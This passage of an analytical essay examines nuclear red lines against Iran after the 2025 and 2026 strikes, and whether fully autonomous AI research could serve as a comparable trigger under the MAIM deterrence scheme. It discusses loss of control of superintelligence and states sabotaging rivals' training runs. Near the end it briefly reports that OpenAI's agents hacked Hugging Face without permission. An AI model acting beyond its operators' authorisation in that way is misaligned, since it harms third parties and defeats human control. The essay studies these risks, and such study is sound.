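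American officials disagreed about whether Iran had resumed its nuclear work. In written testimony for a Senate hearing on 18 March, Gabbard wrote that Iran had not tried to rebuild its ability to enrich since June 2025. Hall and Schneid (2026) report in *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* that she left this out when she spoke and later said she had been short of time. According to the official transcript, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), she instead said that Iran had been "trying to recover" from severe damage to its nuclear infrastructure.

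Under questioning, she stood by the written assessment but added that Iran had "maintained the intention to rebuild". CIA director John Ratcliffe said at the same hearing that Iran was continuing its nuclear development, according to Jewish Insider (2026).

These statements can be reconciled if "rebuild" has more than one meaning. In November 2025 Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran was not enriching uranium anywhere but kept the right to do so. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported his claim alongside satellite images analysed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which showed little activity at the three bombed sites but more construction at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz. Iran had crossed the line if construction counted as rebuilding, but probably not if only enrichment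 did. Neither leader's address specified which activity would count.

Trump made a much stronger claim on 4 March, telling congressional leaders that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon if the United States had not attacked within two weeks. The day before, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi had said that the agency had "no evidence of Iran building a nuclear bomb". Two weeks is hardly enough time to turn highly enriched uranium gas into metal, even for a state that has finished the rest of the device. Asked whether Iran had posed an imminent nuclear threat, Gabbard answered that only the president could determine that, which would mean that Iran could not know in advance whether it had crossed the line.

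| Trigger | Iran in June 2025 | Iran in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any enrichment (Witkoff, 2025) | Crossed years earlier | No enrichment known |
| A bomb's worth of medium-enriched uranium (Netanyahu, 2012) | Crossed | Still crossed, if the stock survived |
| Enrichment to 90 percent | Not shown | Not shown |
| Resumed nuclear work (United States and Israel, after June 2025) | Did not yet exist | Disputed |
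| Work on a weapon | Israel alleged it; US intelligence had not seen it in March | Trump alleged it; the IAEA had no evidence |
| Finished weapon | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The 2025 attack therefore enforced a capability trigger. The 2026 attack is less clear-cut, because its nuclear part targeted a capability that Iran might regain, and the rest concerned missiles, proxies and the regime itself. In both years the attackers' goal was "no nuclear weapon", but they acted on something much earlier than possession of one.

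### Where things stood in late 2026

Sources disagree about whether the second war is over. Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says that a memorandum of understanding ended it in June. Business Standard's *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*, published on 2 December, describes a deadlocked war with an American naval blockade and clashes in the Strait of Hormuz.

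On 13 November the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on Iran. According to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and they had not seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that the agency could not rule out diversion.

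Besides the 60 percent uranium, inspectors have lost track of another 8,599.6 kg enriched to lower levels, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Grossi said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the 60 percent stock was still near Isfahan. The November report mentions regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance there. The Arms Control Association presumes that the IAEA fears Iran is moving uranium toward the new plant. The IAEA had described the traffic in the same terms in February, so it may be routine.

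Iran has refused to let inspectors return until American threats end. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* quotes Iran's message to the IAEA that inspections will not resume until "the root causes of the present situation are addressed".

Iran also refuses to send its uranium abroad. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated this refusal on 11 November. He said Iran needs the material for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, according to the Greek news site Enikos (2026), a use that safeguards agreements allow for. In The Times of Israel's *Iran's FM sets red line on enriched uranium* (2026), Araghchi calls removal of the uranium one of Iran's own red lines.

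These refusals do not rule out every compromise. Before the 2026 war Washington wanted Iran to hand over the stock, but the terms of the June memorandum were less demanding. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes draft language under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, which it could do without sending any abroad. Diluting uranium from 60 percent enrichment to 5 percent would increase the separative work needed to produce a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium about twelvefold. By November, though, the two sides were not negotiating.

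Meanwhile, American leaders had gone back to describing their aim as preventing possession. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in mid-November that "victory is they can never have a nuclear weapon". On 1 December Trump said he no longer sought an agreement with Iran and summed up his view as "You cannot let Iran have a nuclear weapon." Neither man mentioned zero enrichment in these remarks.

Iran would be taking a risk if it concluded that it may now do anything short of building a bomb. JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026) relays a CBS News report that the United States and Israel were considering another offensive, though Trump had not decided, and that Israel was worried about missile production and about nuclear work moving underground. Rai's *US could hit Iran's Pickaxe Mountain nuclear site if strikes resume* (2026) quotes Trump as saying on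 26 November that any new strikes would "absolutely hit Pickaxe Mountain", but also as saying that he had seen no "real activity" there.

### The case that force worked

The attacks stopped Iran's known enrichment. Grossi said in October 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026). Before June 2025, Iran's declared plants could in theory have turned uranium enriched to 60 percent into enough weapons-grade material for one bomb in less than a day. To do that now, Iran would need a plant that survived the bombing or one that nobody has found. The United States waited longer with Pakistan and North Korea, and both now have nuclear weapons.

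This argument assumes that Iran was going to build a bomb. By 2025 Iran had been enriching uranium to 60 percent for four years, and American intelligence still saw no decision to go further. If Iran meant to remain a threshold state, the attack destroyed a capability without preventing a weapon. The result has not lasted well either. Israel and the United States went back to war eight months after the first campaign, and within another nine months they were reportedly discussing a third campaign.

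The surviving stock is the larger weakness. Enriching 60 percent uranium to weapons grade takes only about 126 SWU for one bomb. A hidden plant with a capacity of 1,000 SWU a year, one-sixtieth of the lower estimate for Iran's capacity before the strikes, could do this in 46 days and process the entire stock in about 16 months. Bombing large plants therefore reduces the danger less once a state has accumulated highly enriched uranium.

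### The case that force backfired

Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iran's nuclear facilities almost every day. Iran still allowed some access after the first attack. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025) reports that after an agreement that September, Iran admitted inspectors to the Bushehr power plant, the Tehran research reactor and three other undamaged facilities in Tehran. By November 2026, inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

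Iran and the Western powers blame each other for the lack of inspections. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason kept inspectors away. Iran's envoy to the IAEA replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, as quoted in Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

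The bombing prevented the inspectors' visit to the Isfahan plant on 13 June 2025, but Iran has kept inspectors out for the year and a half since, in violation of its safeguards agreement. Other penalties have not persuaded it to let them back in. The European powers restored UN sanctions in September 2025, partly because Iran would not readmit inspectors, and a year later the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council.

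A trigger set at enriched material depends on someone being able to measure it. In 2012 inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium gas enriched to 20 percent to a tenth of a kilogram. The figure of 440.9 kg is now a historical estimate, and governments must judge Iran's progress from satellite images and secret intelligence. These may reveal a good deal, but at the hearing of March 2026 senior officials of one government described the same programme in conflicting ways, and outsiders had even less information.

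There is less evidence that the attacks strengthened Iran's wish for a bomb. Jewish Insider's *Gabbard* (2025) shows that open discussion of nuclear weapons inside the regime was already increasing before the first strike, so such discussion afterwards is weak evidence of the attacks' effect. The change of leadership may matter more, because the American assessment had rested partly on Khamenei's refusal to authorise a weapon, and the opening strikes of 2026 killed him.

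Two senior Iranian sources told Reuters that his successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, had ordered that the near-weapons-grade uranium stay in the country. A leader might give that order because he wanted a bomb, was hedging, or wanted something to bargain with. Iran has sent Washington a nuclear proposal through Qatar but will discuss it only after the United States meets seven other demands.

### What would settle the question

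The most useful fact to know would be whether and when Iran's leaders decided to build a weapon. If they decided before 13 June 2025, the attacks interrupted a real weapons programme. If they decided afterwards, the attacks probably helped to cause the decision. If they never decided to build one, the attacks did not prevent a bomb, and they led to the loss of inspections that could have shown this. Iranian records or declassified intelligence could establish the date, but historians waited decades for the comparable papers on Israel and Pakistan.

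Inspectors could answer some other questions within weeks of returning. Finding the 60 percent uranium untouched in the tunnels would show that Iran had not used the months without inspection to move toward a bomb. A large shortfall would suggest that it had, though a small one might only reflect damage from the bombing. At the Isfahan plant, inspectors could check whether Iran had installed centrifuges, and dust samples could reveal how far it had enriched uranium there.

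Analysts first took Pickaxe Mountain for a centrifuge assembly site, but construction in late 2025 suggested that Iran might be expanding its plans. If Iran intended to put an enrichment plant there before June 2025, that would support Netanyahu's claim that it was moving its programme out of reach. If it adopted the plan only after the strikes, the bombing probably prompted it to move the work underground.

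## What does an earlier trigger gain, and what does it cost?

An earlier trigger gains time. The state that drew the red line has to notice that its rival has crossed it, decide what to do, and act before the rival has a weapon. Let T be the time from the trigger to a finished weapon, D the time to detect the crossing, and R the time to decide and act. A threat to prevent the weapon can work only if

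T > D + R.

MIRI's conditions for deterrence already require that the deterring state can monitor its red line. Under the inequality, the state must also get the information early enough for it to be useful.

### How much time each trigger leaves

With invented but plausible figures, in months, the condition gives the following margins (T − D − R).

| Trigger | Time to a weapon (T) | Time to detect (D) | Time to decide and act (R) | Margin |
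|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished weapon | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| A bomb's worth of 60% uranium, warhead work not begun | 7 | 1 | 3 | +3 |
| A bomb's worth of 60% uranium, warhead otherwise ready | 1 | 1 | 3 | −3 |
| First enrichment plant, declared | 48 | 1 | 12 | +35 |
| First enrichment plant, hidden for two years | 48 | 24 | 12 | +12 |

A red line set at possession of a finished weapon always fails this test because T is zero by definition. Better intelligence or faster bombers can therefore shrink the deficit but never remove it.

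If the trigger is a stock of enriched uranium, the time it gains depends on how much of the rest of the weapon the state has already built, which can't be inferred from the stock. In this example, a state that starts on the warhead only after crossing the line needs seven months. A state with the same stock that has secretly built everything except the core needs about one month, for the last enrichment, conversion to metal and machining.

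The margin also depends on the inspection schedule. If inspectors visit every three months and need another month to analyse their samples, detection takes between one and four months. With T at seven months and R at three, the margin is three months if the rival crosses the line just before a visit. It falls to zero if the rival crosses just after one, and a rival that knows the schedule can time its crossing that way.

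Using an enrichment plant as the trigger leaves a comfortable margin for a response, even if the plant stays hidden for two years. The example allows a year for the response because a government that has years left to act, and can point only to a plant, has less reason to hurry and may waste the time it has gained. The US government knew about Pakistan's enrichment plant by 1979, eleven years before it stopped certifying that Pakistan had no bomb.

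Acting early can also make success more likely. Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main nuclear facility when Israel bombed it, and neither was on the verge of building a weapon. For Iran, Fuhrmann listed six sites that an attacker would probably have to destroy, including two enrichment plants and two reactors.

### How many alarms would be false

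A line drawn early also applies to states that would never have built a bomb. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a state which crosses the line is heading for one. Let B mean that a state builds a bomb and C that it crosses the line. Then

P(B given C) = P(C given B) × P(B) / [P(C given B) × P(B) + P(C given not B) × P(not B)].

Ten of the 31 latent states that Fuhrmann and Tkach counted built a bomb. Suppose that there are 190 states in the world and that these ten are the only builders. Without information about its plants, a state has a 10 in 190 chance of being a builder, or 5.3 percent. All ten builders cross a line set at capability, and so do 21 of the other 180 states, or 11.7 percent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a state that crosses the line is a builder is 0.053 / (0.053 + 0.947 × 0.117), or 32 percent.

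The assumed number of states cancels out, so the result is 10 in 31. Learning that a state has crossed the line raises the estimated probability of a bomb sixfold, but about two alarms in three would still be false. This ratio comes from past cases, so it is only a rough guide to new ones.

The latency counts cover plants but not stocks of fissile material, so we have to assume how many peaceful states would cross a red line set at possessing that material. Japan would be one, because it holds plutonium. The table shows results for two assumed numbers of such states.

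| Trigger | Builders that cross | Other states that cross | Chance that a state crossing is a builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent capability | 10 | 21 | 32% |
| A bomb's worth of material, if a third of the others have it | 10 | 7 | 59% |
| A bomb's worth of material, if a seventh of the others have it | 10 | 3 | 77% |
| Finished weapon | 10 | 0 | 100% |

The last figure holds only for states that really have a weapon, but governments act on reports, which can be wrong. Suppose an intelligence service detects 90 percent of real weapons and wrongly reports a weapon in 5 percent of other cases. If the suspect had a 32 percent chance of having a bomb before the report, the report raises it to 90 percent, but if the chance was 5 percent, it rises to only 49 percent. A late trigger can therefore produce false alarms too, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that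 turned out not to exist. These false alarms come from misjudging what the rival has, rather than what it intends, as happens with an early trigger.

How much certainty a government needs depends on what it stands to lose. If p is the chance that the rival is building a bomb, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, L the harm the bomb would do and c the cost of attacking, then an attack is worthwhile only if

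p × s × L > c.

With s at 50 percent, the harm from the bomb would have to be more than six times the harm from the attack if p is 32 percent, and 3.4 times if p is 59 percent. The formula leaves out the possibility that the attack persuades the rival to build a bomb, which would raise the required ratio further.

A government could reduce false alarms by adding a second test, such as concealment. If eight of the ten builders and four of the 21 other states had hidden their plants (these numbers are also invented), eight of the 12 states with hidden plants, or 67 percent, would be builders. But the line would miss the two builders that worked in the open. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thinks that governments neglect evidence of this kind because they prefer tangible indicators. He argues that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too heavily on where to set the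 red line. He thinks Cold War debates similarly focused on the nuclear balance and treaty loopholes and paid too little attention to Soviet goals.

### Which threats states carry out

A rival can make the same calculation about what an attacker would gain and lose. The attacker may lose as much by striking an enrichment plant as by striking a warhead workshop, but the plant is weaker evidence that a bomb is coming. The rival therefore has more reason to doubt a threat to strike the plant.

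In 2007 Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor at al Kibar in Syria that had not yet begun operating. Bush declined. In his memoir, quoted by Fuhrmann, he wrote that the air force could easily destroy the reactor but that bombing a country "with no warning or announced justification would create severe blowback." Israel, which felt in greater danger than the United States, judged the same early-stage reactor worth an attack and bombed it that September. Few leaders condemned the strike. Bush's reason also suggests a reply to the objection about credibility, since a government that has declared its line in advance has already given the warning and justification he thought were missing.

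Waiting until a rival has a weapon doesn't make the threat to attack credible, because the rival can then threaten nuclear retaliation. Governments have still considered attacks at that stage. Some American officials called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but neither country carried out the strikes.

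In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled a data set of cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and analyzed it statistically to find what made this more likely. They expected states to act when a particular country's bomb would threaten them most, and tested three signs of such a threat: previous violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the target, and opposed foreign-policy interests. The evidence supported their theory.

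The coefficient for previous violent conflict was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, which is significant at the 1 percent level. If the model is a logit, a common choice for yes-or-no outcomes, such a conflict multiplies the odds of an attack or a serious plan by about 17. The 95 percent confidence interval is very wide, from about 2 to 124, as expected for such a rare event, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size. In 2020 Fox and colleagues obtained the same estimate from the original data and code, but did not test it under other reasonable models.

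In a working paper with the same title, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009) reported findings that challenge the belief that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. States will accept serious consequences if the threat seems great enough. Some cases Fuhrmann later described suggest otherwise. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute, partly because officials feared condemnation. The United States decided against attacking Chinese and North Korean plants partly because the military consequences looked too severe.

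The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Kahuta counts as a case in which a government seriously considered an attack, even though India never struck. Grouping such cases with actual attacks can hide drawbacks that matter only at the final decision, and those drawbacks determine whether a government carries out its threat.

None of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps tested is a technical milestone. Fuhrmann adds that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although four democracies (Australia, Britain, France and India) built the bomb or considered building it. Israel attacked Iraq, which it had fought in two wars, but did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants, although Algeria may have wanted the bomb and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. This suggests that a red line at capability is believable mainly to an enemy. A government could announce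 the same line for every country, but few people would expect it to bomb a friendly democracy for opening an enrichment plant.

### Stopping just short, or advancing in small steps

A rival can also see from a clearly marked line how far it can safely go. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child first puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No single movement seems to justify a punishment, and soon the parent is only asking him not to swim out of sight.

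The political scientist Dan Altman has a broader theory of this kind of manoeuvre, which he calls advancing without attacking. In his account, states in a crisis look for gaps in each other's red lines and take what they can without giving the other side a clear reason to use force. The tactic can also weaken the line itself. War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, gives the example of North Korea's limited acts of violence against South Korea, which are too small to bring retaliation but make the American commitment look porous.

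Altman's theory depends on the other side's reluctance to use force first. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* objects that neither India nor Pakistan hesitates to use force when an opportunity arises. Iran's experience supports the objection, since stopping short of 90 percent enrichment did not keep Israel and the United States from bombing its plants. Slow, repeated advance is also not the usual way to seize territory, and Altman's own data on land grabs since 1918 contain only a few cases of it.

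A government can also defend itself by adding the steps together. Suppose that a rival's bomb would do 100 units of harm, that an attack would do 30 and be certain to work, and that each step makes a bomb 10 percentage points more likely. No single step is worth an attack, since it adds only 10 units of expected harm. After the fourth step, the expected harm is 40 units, more than the attack would do, so an attack is worthwhile. The government then has the political difficulty of explaining why it is going to war over a step no larger than the three it accepted.

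Rivals may stop just short of a red line, which is a strong argument for drawing it early. A state that stops just below a finished weapon may be days from having one, while a state that stops before building its first enrichment plant is years away. If rivals will always go as far as the line allows, the state drawing it should put it at a point where it can tolerate them stopping.

Michael Singh of the Washington Institute disagreed with those who would avoid the problem by keeping the line vague, so that the rival cannot tell how far it may go. He wrote *Defining Our Red Lines* (Singh, 2012) when one estimate put Iran two to four months from enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb. He argued that stated red lines are meant to help diplomacy and prevent conflict, and do not lead automatically to war. He also observed that Iran had advanced carefully despite its bluster. A careful rival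 is the most likely to respect a clear line, but also the most likely to move right up to it.

### If stopping does not bring safety

Schelling pointed out that the threat "one more step and I shoot" works only with an implied promise not to shoot if the other person stops. A rival that doubts this promise has good reason to hurry.

Past attacks suggest that a government cannot count on nuclear caution to protect it. Fuhrmann points out that Osiraq, the Iraqi reactor Israel destroyed in 1981, was a French-supplied civilian plant under IAEA safeguards. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times during the Iran–Iraq War, as part of a campaign against economic and industrial targets. Iran was not known to be enriching uranium when the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026.

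An early red line makes a promise not to attack a rival that stays below it easier to keep, but harder for the rival to trust. If Iran had no enrichment plant, Israel would have less to fear and so less temptation to attack. But Iran could no longer respond to a broken promise by threatening to build a bomb quickly. If the line were set at a finished weapon, Iran could keep a large programme as insurance, but that programme would give Israel a continuing reason to attack.

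Inspections can let a state prove that it is complying, so that it does not have to rely entirely on its rival's goodwill. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of arms control by Vaynman and Volpe, describes how West Germany worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would use the NPT to steal nuclear technology. But West German officials also saw that inspections would let Moscow confirm that they were not secretly building a bomb, which would lower its incentive to attack.

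### Attacks on suspicion

Uncertainty about hidden work can cause a preventive war even if the rival is not building anything. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) assumes that a state may attack to stop a large, rapid shift in power, and argues that most such shifts come from deliberate military investment rather than economic growth. When rivals can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. But a state that can hide the investment may be tempted to arm secretly and present its rivals with a completed buildup. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. The paper uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example.

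The earlier formula for when an attack is worthwhile shows how such a war can follow from a rational decision. Suppose an attack would certainly succeed and would do a fifth as much harm as a rival's bomb. The attacker should then act once it thinks there is more than a 20 percent chance of a hidden programme. At that threshold, four out of five attacks would hit states without one. If better weapons halve the harm from attacking, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and nine out of ten attacks would hit states without a programme. Debs and Monteiro's model has the same troubling implication, that more effective preventive wars are more likely to target states that are not arming.

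This favours a line at activity that outsiders can see. A rule against enrichment plants is closer than a rule against warhead work to the case in which threats keep the peace, but a state can hide a centrifuge plant too. Inspections help under either rule, but military enforcement can undo that benefit, as it did in Iran.

### Telling civilian from military use

False alarms and hidden work are both worse when a civilian programme looks like a military one. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "distinguishability" for how easily the two can be told apart. They judge it by physical appearance, deployment patterns, how far civilian and military development follow the same path, and how fast a state can convert one use into the other. They also measure integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Inspecting a highly integrated technology may expose secrets unrelated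 to the agreement, so states are less willing to allow inspections.

The two measures lead them to expect different kinds of arms control.

| | Used narrowly | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and military uses easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from 1970 | Agreements with limited inspection or none, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreements with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone", as with cyber weapons |

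They tested this on 24 weapons technologies, splitting some into separate periods when the technology changed, which gave 29 cases. They rate the support for their theory as strong in 23 cases, moderate in one and neutral in five. Because they judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves, these ratings are less independent than a statistical test would be. The history of rockets is still persuasive, because the technology changed while the two superpowers remained rivals. In 1964 the superpowers could not agree to freeze their missile forces, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, and it rejected the inspections that the United States wanted. By the early 1970s, missiles were in hardened silos and space rockets stood on well-known open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed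 on limits.

Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish on all four counts. A 1957 CIA report said that a country with fairly large reactors and processing plants needed "only relatively little investment" to start a weapons programme. In 1967 a senior American official said the NPT needed safeguards because governments could often find a nuclear plant without help, but usually could not tell what went on inside it without inspection.

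A government can therefore see that a rival has reached the threshold capability without knowing what the rival intends to do with it. Inspections supply some of this information, and Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accept them because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of their military power. An inspector at an enrichment hall learns little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe do not expect AI to be isolated in this way, because they consider it widely used and hard to sort into civilian and military applications.

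Their theory concerns agreements, whereas a state can announce a red line on its own. But short of war, it needs the rival's consent to send inspectors. Where only inspectors can tell fuel production from bomb production, a red line triggered by enriched material needs the rival's cooperation to work well.

### The three nuclear triggers compared

Five criteria for judging a trigger follow from these arguments. The first is warning time, the margin left after detection and response. The second is visibility, or how easily outsiders can tell that a rival has crossed the line. The third is false alarms, which occur when states that were not heading for a bomb cross the line. The fourth is the credibility of both the threat and the promise to leave a compliant rival alone. The fifth is how much peaceful activity the line forbids.

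The earliest trigger would restrict civilian nuclear activity much more than later ones. A red line at the finished weapon forbids nothing that a power company needs. A line at a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium would not affect ordinary reactor fuel, though it could restrict some research reactors and naval propulsion. A similar line for plutonium would prevent the large-scale plutonium recycling that Japan plans. The earliest trigger, a ban on all enrichment and reprocessing, would leave countries dependent on foreign suppliers for enriched fuel.

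The scores below are judgements. Those for enriched material assume regular inspections, without which the material's visibility would be poor and its warning time unreliable.

| Criterion | Latent capability | Enriched material | Finished weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning time | Good: usually years | Fair: months, or weeks if the warhead is ready | Poor: none |
| Visibility | Fair: large plants are easier to find than small hidden ones | Good: inspectors can measure declared stocks | Poor: the last steps need only small workshops, and a test may never come |
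| False alarms | Poor: about two in three on past counts | Fair: about one in four to two in five on the assumptions above | Good: none, if the intelligence is right |
| Credibility | Fair against an enemy, poor as a general rule | Fair: stronger evidence of a bomb, but open to small steps | Poor: the rival may be able to retaliate with the bomb |
| Civilian cost | High: no domestic enrichment or reprocessing | Low for uranium, higher for plutonium | None |

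## Would autonomous AI research work as the trigger?

A state waiting for its rival to finish a nuclear weapon knows what it is waiting for, but AI has no comparable object. The closest equivalent to an assembled weapon would be superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and because it would be software, the data centre running it might look the same from outside before and after it was built.

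### Superintelligence as the weapon

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a scheme of deterrence by sabotage, starts from the premise that no great power would tolerate a rival's superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives two reasons. The rival might use it to cancel out nuclear deterrence, for example by locating every missile submarine or building an impenetrable missile defence, or it might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger every country, including its own. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect threatened states to begin with espionage, then covertly tamper with training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, and to consider missile strikes on data centres only if those failed.

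The danger of losing control of AI has no close nuclear counterpart. A stock of plutonium is less alarming when a peaceful government holds it, but even a peaceful laboratory could lose control of its AI. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about this risk, states would not have to judge their rivals' intentions to apply a red line for AI. The need to judge intentions was a serious weakness of a nuclear red line set at latent capability. States would still have to distinguish research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not.

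*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes the objection that even a superintelligence might fail to disarm a nuclear power. Governments can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and an attack on the launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. A state could then tolerate a rival's superintelligence much as it tolerates a rival's missiles.

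Delaney gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would sabotage American AI enough to delay it by six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6). These are one analyst's guesses, but they show how MAIM could fail even if each step is more likely than not.

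Even for those who accept the premise, superintelligence itself would be too late a trigger. As with a finished bomb, there would be no time between crossing the line and the outcome it was meant to prevent. A new nuclear state can only threaten to retaliate against an attack, but in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr argues that a state which reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent it.

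Superintelligence may also have no decisive moment of arrival to wait for. Delaney argues that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not by itself give the United States supremacy. The gap between the two countries matters more, and China would probably keep its power if its AI always stayed nearly as good. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects many of the advantages to take years, because people must still validate scientific discoveries and manufacture new goods.

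A government could set its red line at the gap between its AI and a rival's, but the rival might then cross the line simply because the government's own programme had stalled. The government would also need to measure both countries' AI accurately. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

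Critics of MAIM note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. Suppose one country is six months ahead and then speeds up its research tenfold, while its rival continues at the old pace. A year later, the leader has made ten years of progress and the rival has made one, so the lead has grown to nine and a half years. On this argument, the dangerous event is the speedup, which comes before superintelligence and might serve as a trigger.

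### The trigger that MAIM names

Hendrycks and colleagues call this process an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to research in which AI assists people. In their illustration, a developer builds one AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and then makes 10,000 copies, nominally equal to a million researchers. They assume the actual speedup would be far smaller, but reason that even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI progress into a year.

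Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a recursion is the most plausible route to dominance, that it could also lead to a loss of control, and that most of the leading AI companies plan to attempt one. A red line there would be much narrower than a ban on advanced AI, since companies could still sell chatbots and coding tools. They also think it would leave enough time, because by their account most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If that proved too short, they say, the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM recommends would help states enforce an earlier line.

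Hendrycks and Khoja do not think the line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws that depend on words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat triggered by "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would be too vague to guide anyone, but they think governments could begin with a partly vague line and clarify it through continuing talks.

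"Autonomous" can also describe an AI that acts without its operators' permission, as when OpenAI's agents hacked the AI startup Hugging Face in July 2026. MAIM's trigger concerns research without human direction, whether or not anyone authorised it. A fleet of obedient AIs could therefore meet it by carrying out a recursion that their own government had ordered, while an AI that disobeyed people without doing any research would not.

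### Stopping just short of full autonomy

David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, tests the proposal against his three conditions for a workable line. The first is that a rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line. The word "fully" makes this condition hard to meet, because a laboratory might get most of the acceleration it wants while people still do part of the work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic, faults the company's argument for overlooking this possibility.

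A simple formula shows how much acceleration is possible. Let *a* be the share of research work that AI takes over and *s* its speed at that work compared with people. If tasks follow one another and nothing else limits progress, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − a) + a/s].

With AI working at 100 times human speed, as in the illustration of a recursion, the results are as follows.

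| Share of the work done by AI | Research speeds up by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 50 |
| 100% | 100 |

Fitting a decade of research into a year requires AI to do about 91 percent of the work. People could still be doing the other 9 percent, so a state could reach this speed without crossing a red line set at full autonomy. Removing people from the final 1 percent would double the speed, but by then research would already be moving 50 times faster than before.

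A laboratory could also avoid reaching full autonomy by keeping an employee whose only job was to approve each new model. A line at full autonomy therefore resembles a line at an assembled bomb. It permits every step short of removing the last person from the research, even though it sounds early because it comes before superintelligence. Obama's line similarly permitted Iran to come within "one screwdriver's turn" of a weapon.

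### At what percentage should a rival act?

The obvious remedy is to draw the line at partial automation, and Anthropic has published figures that show what this would involve. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that rates Anthropic's research on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3, it can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it finds the problem, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use without human involvement.

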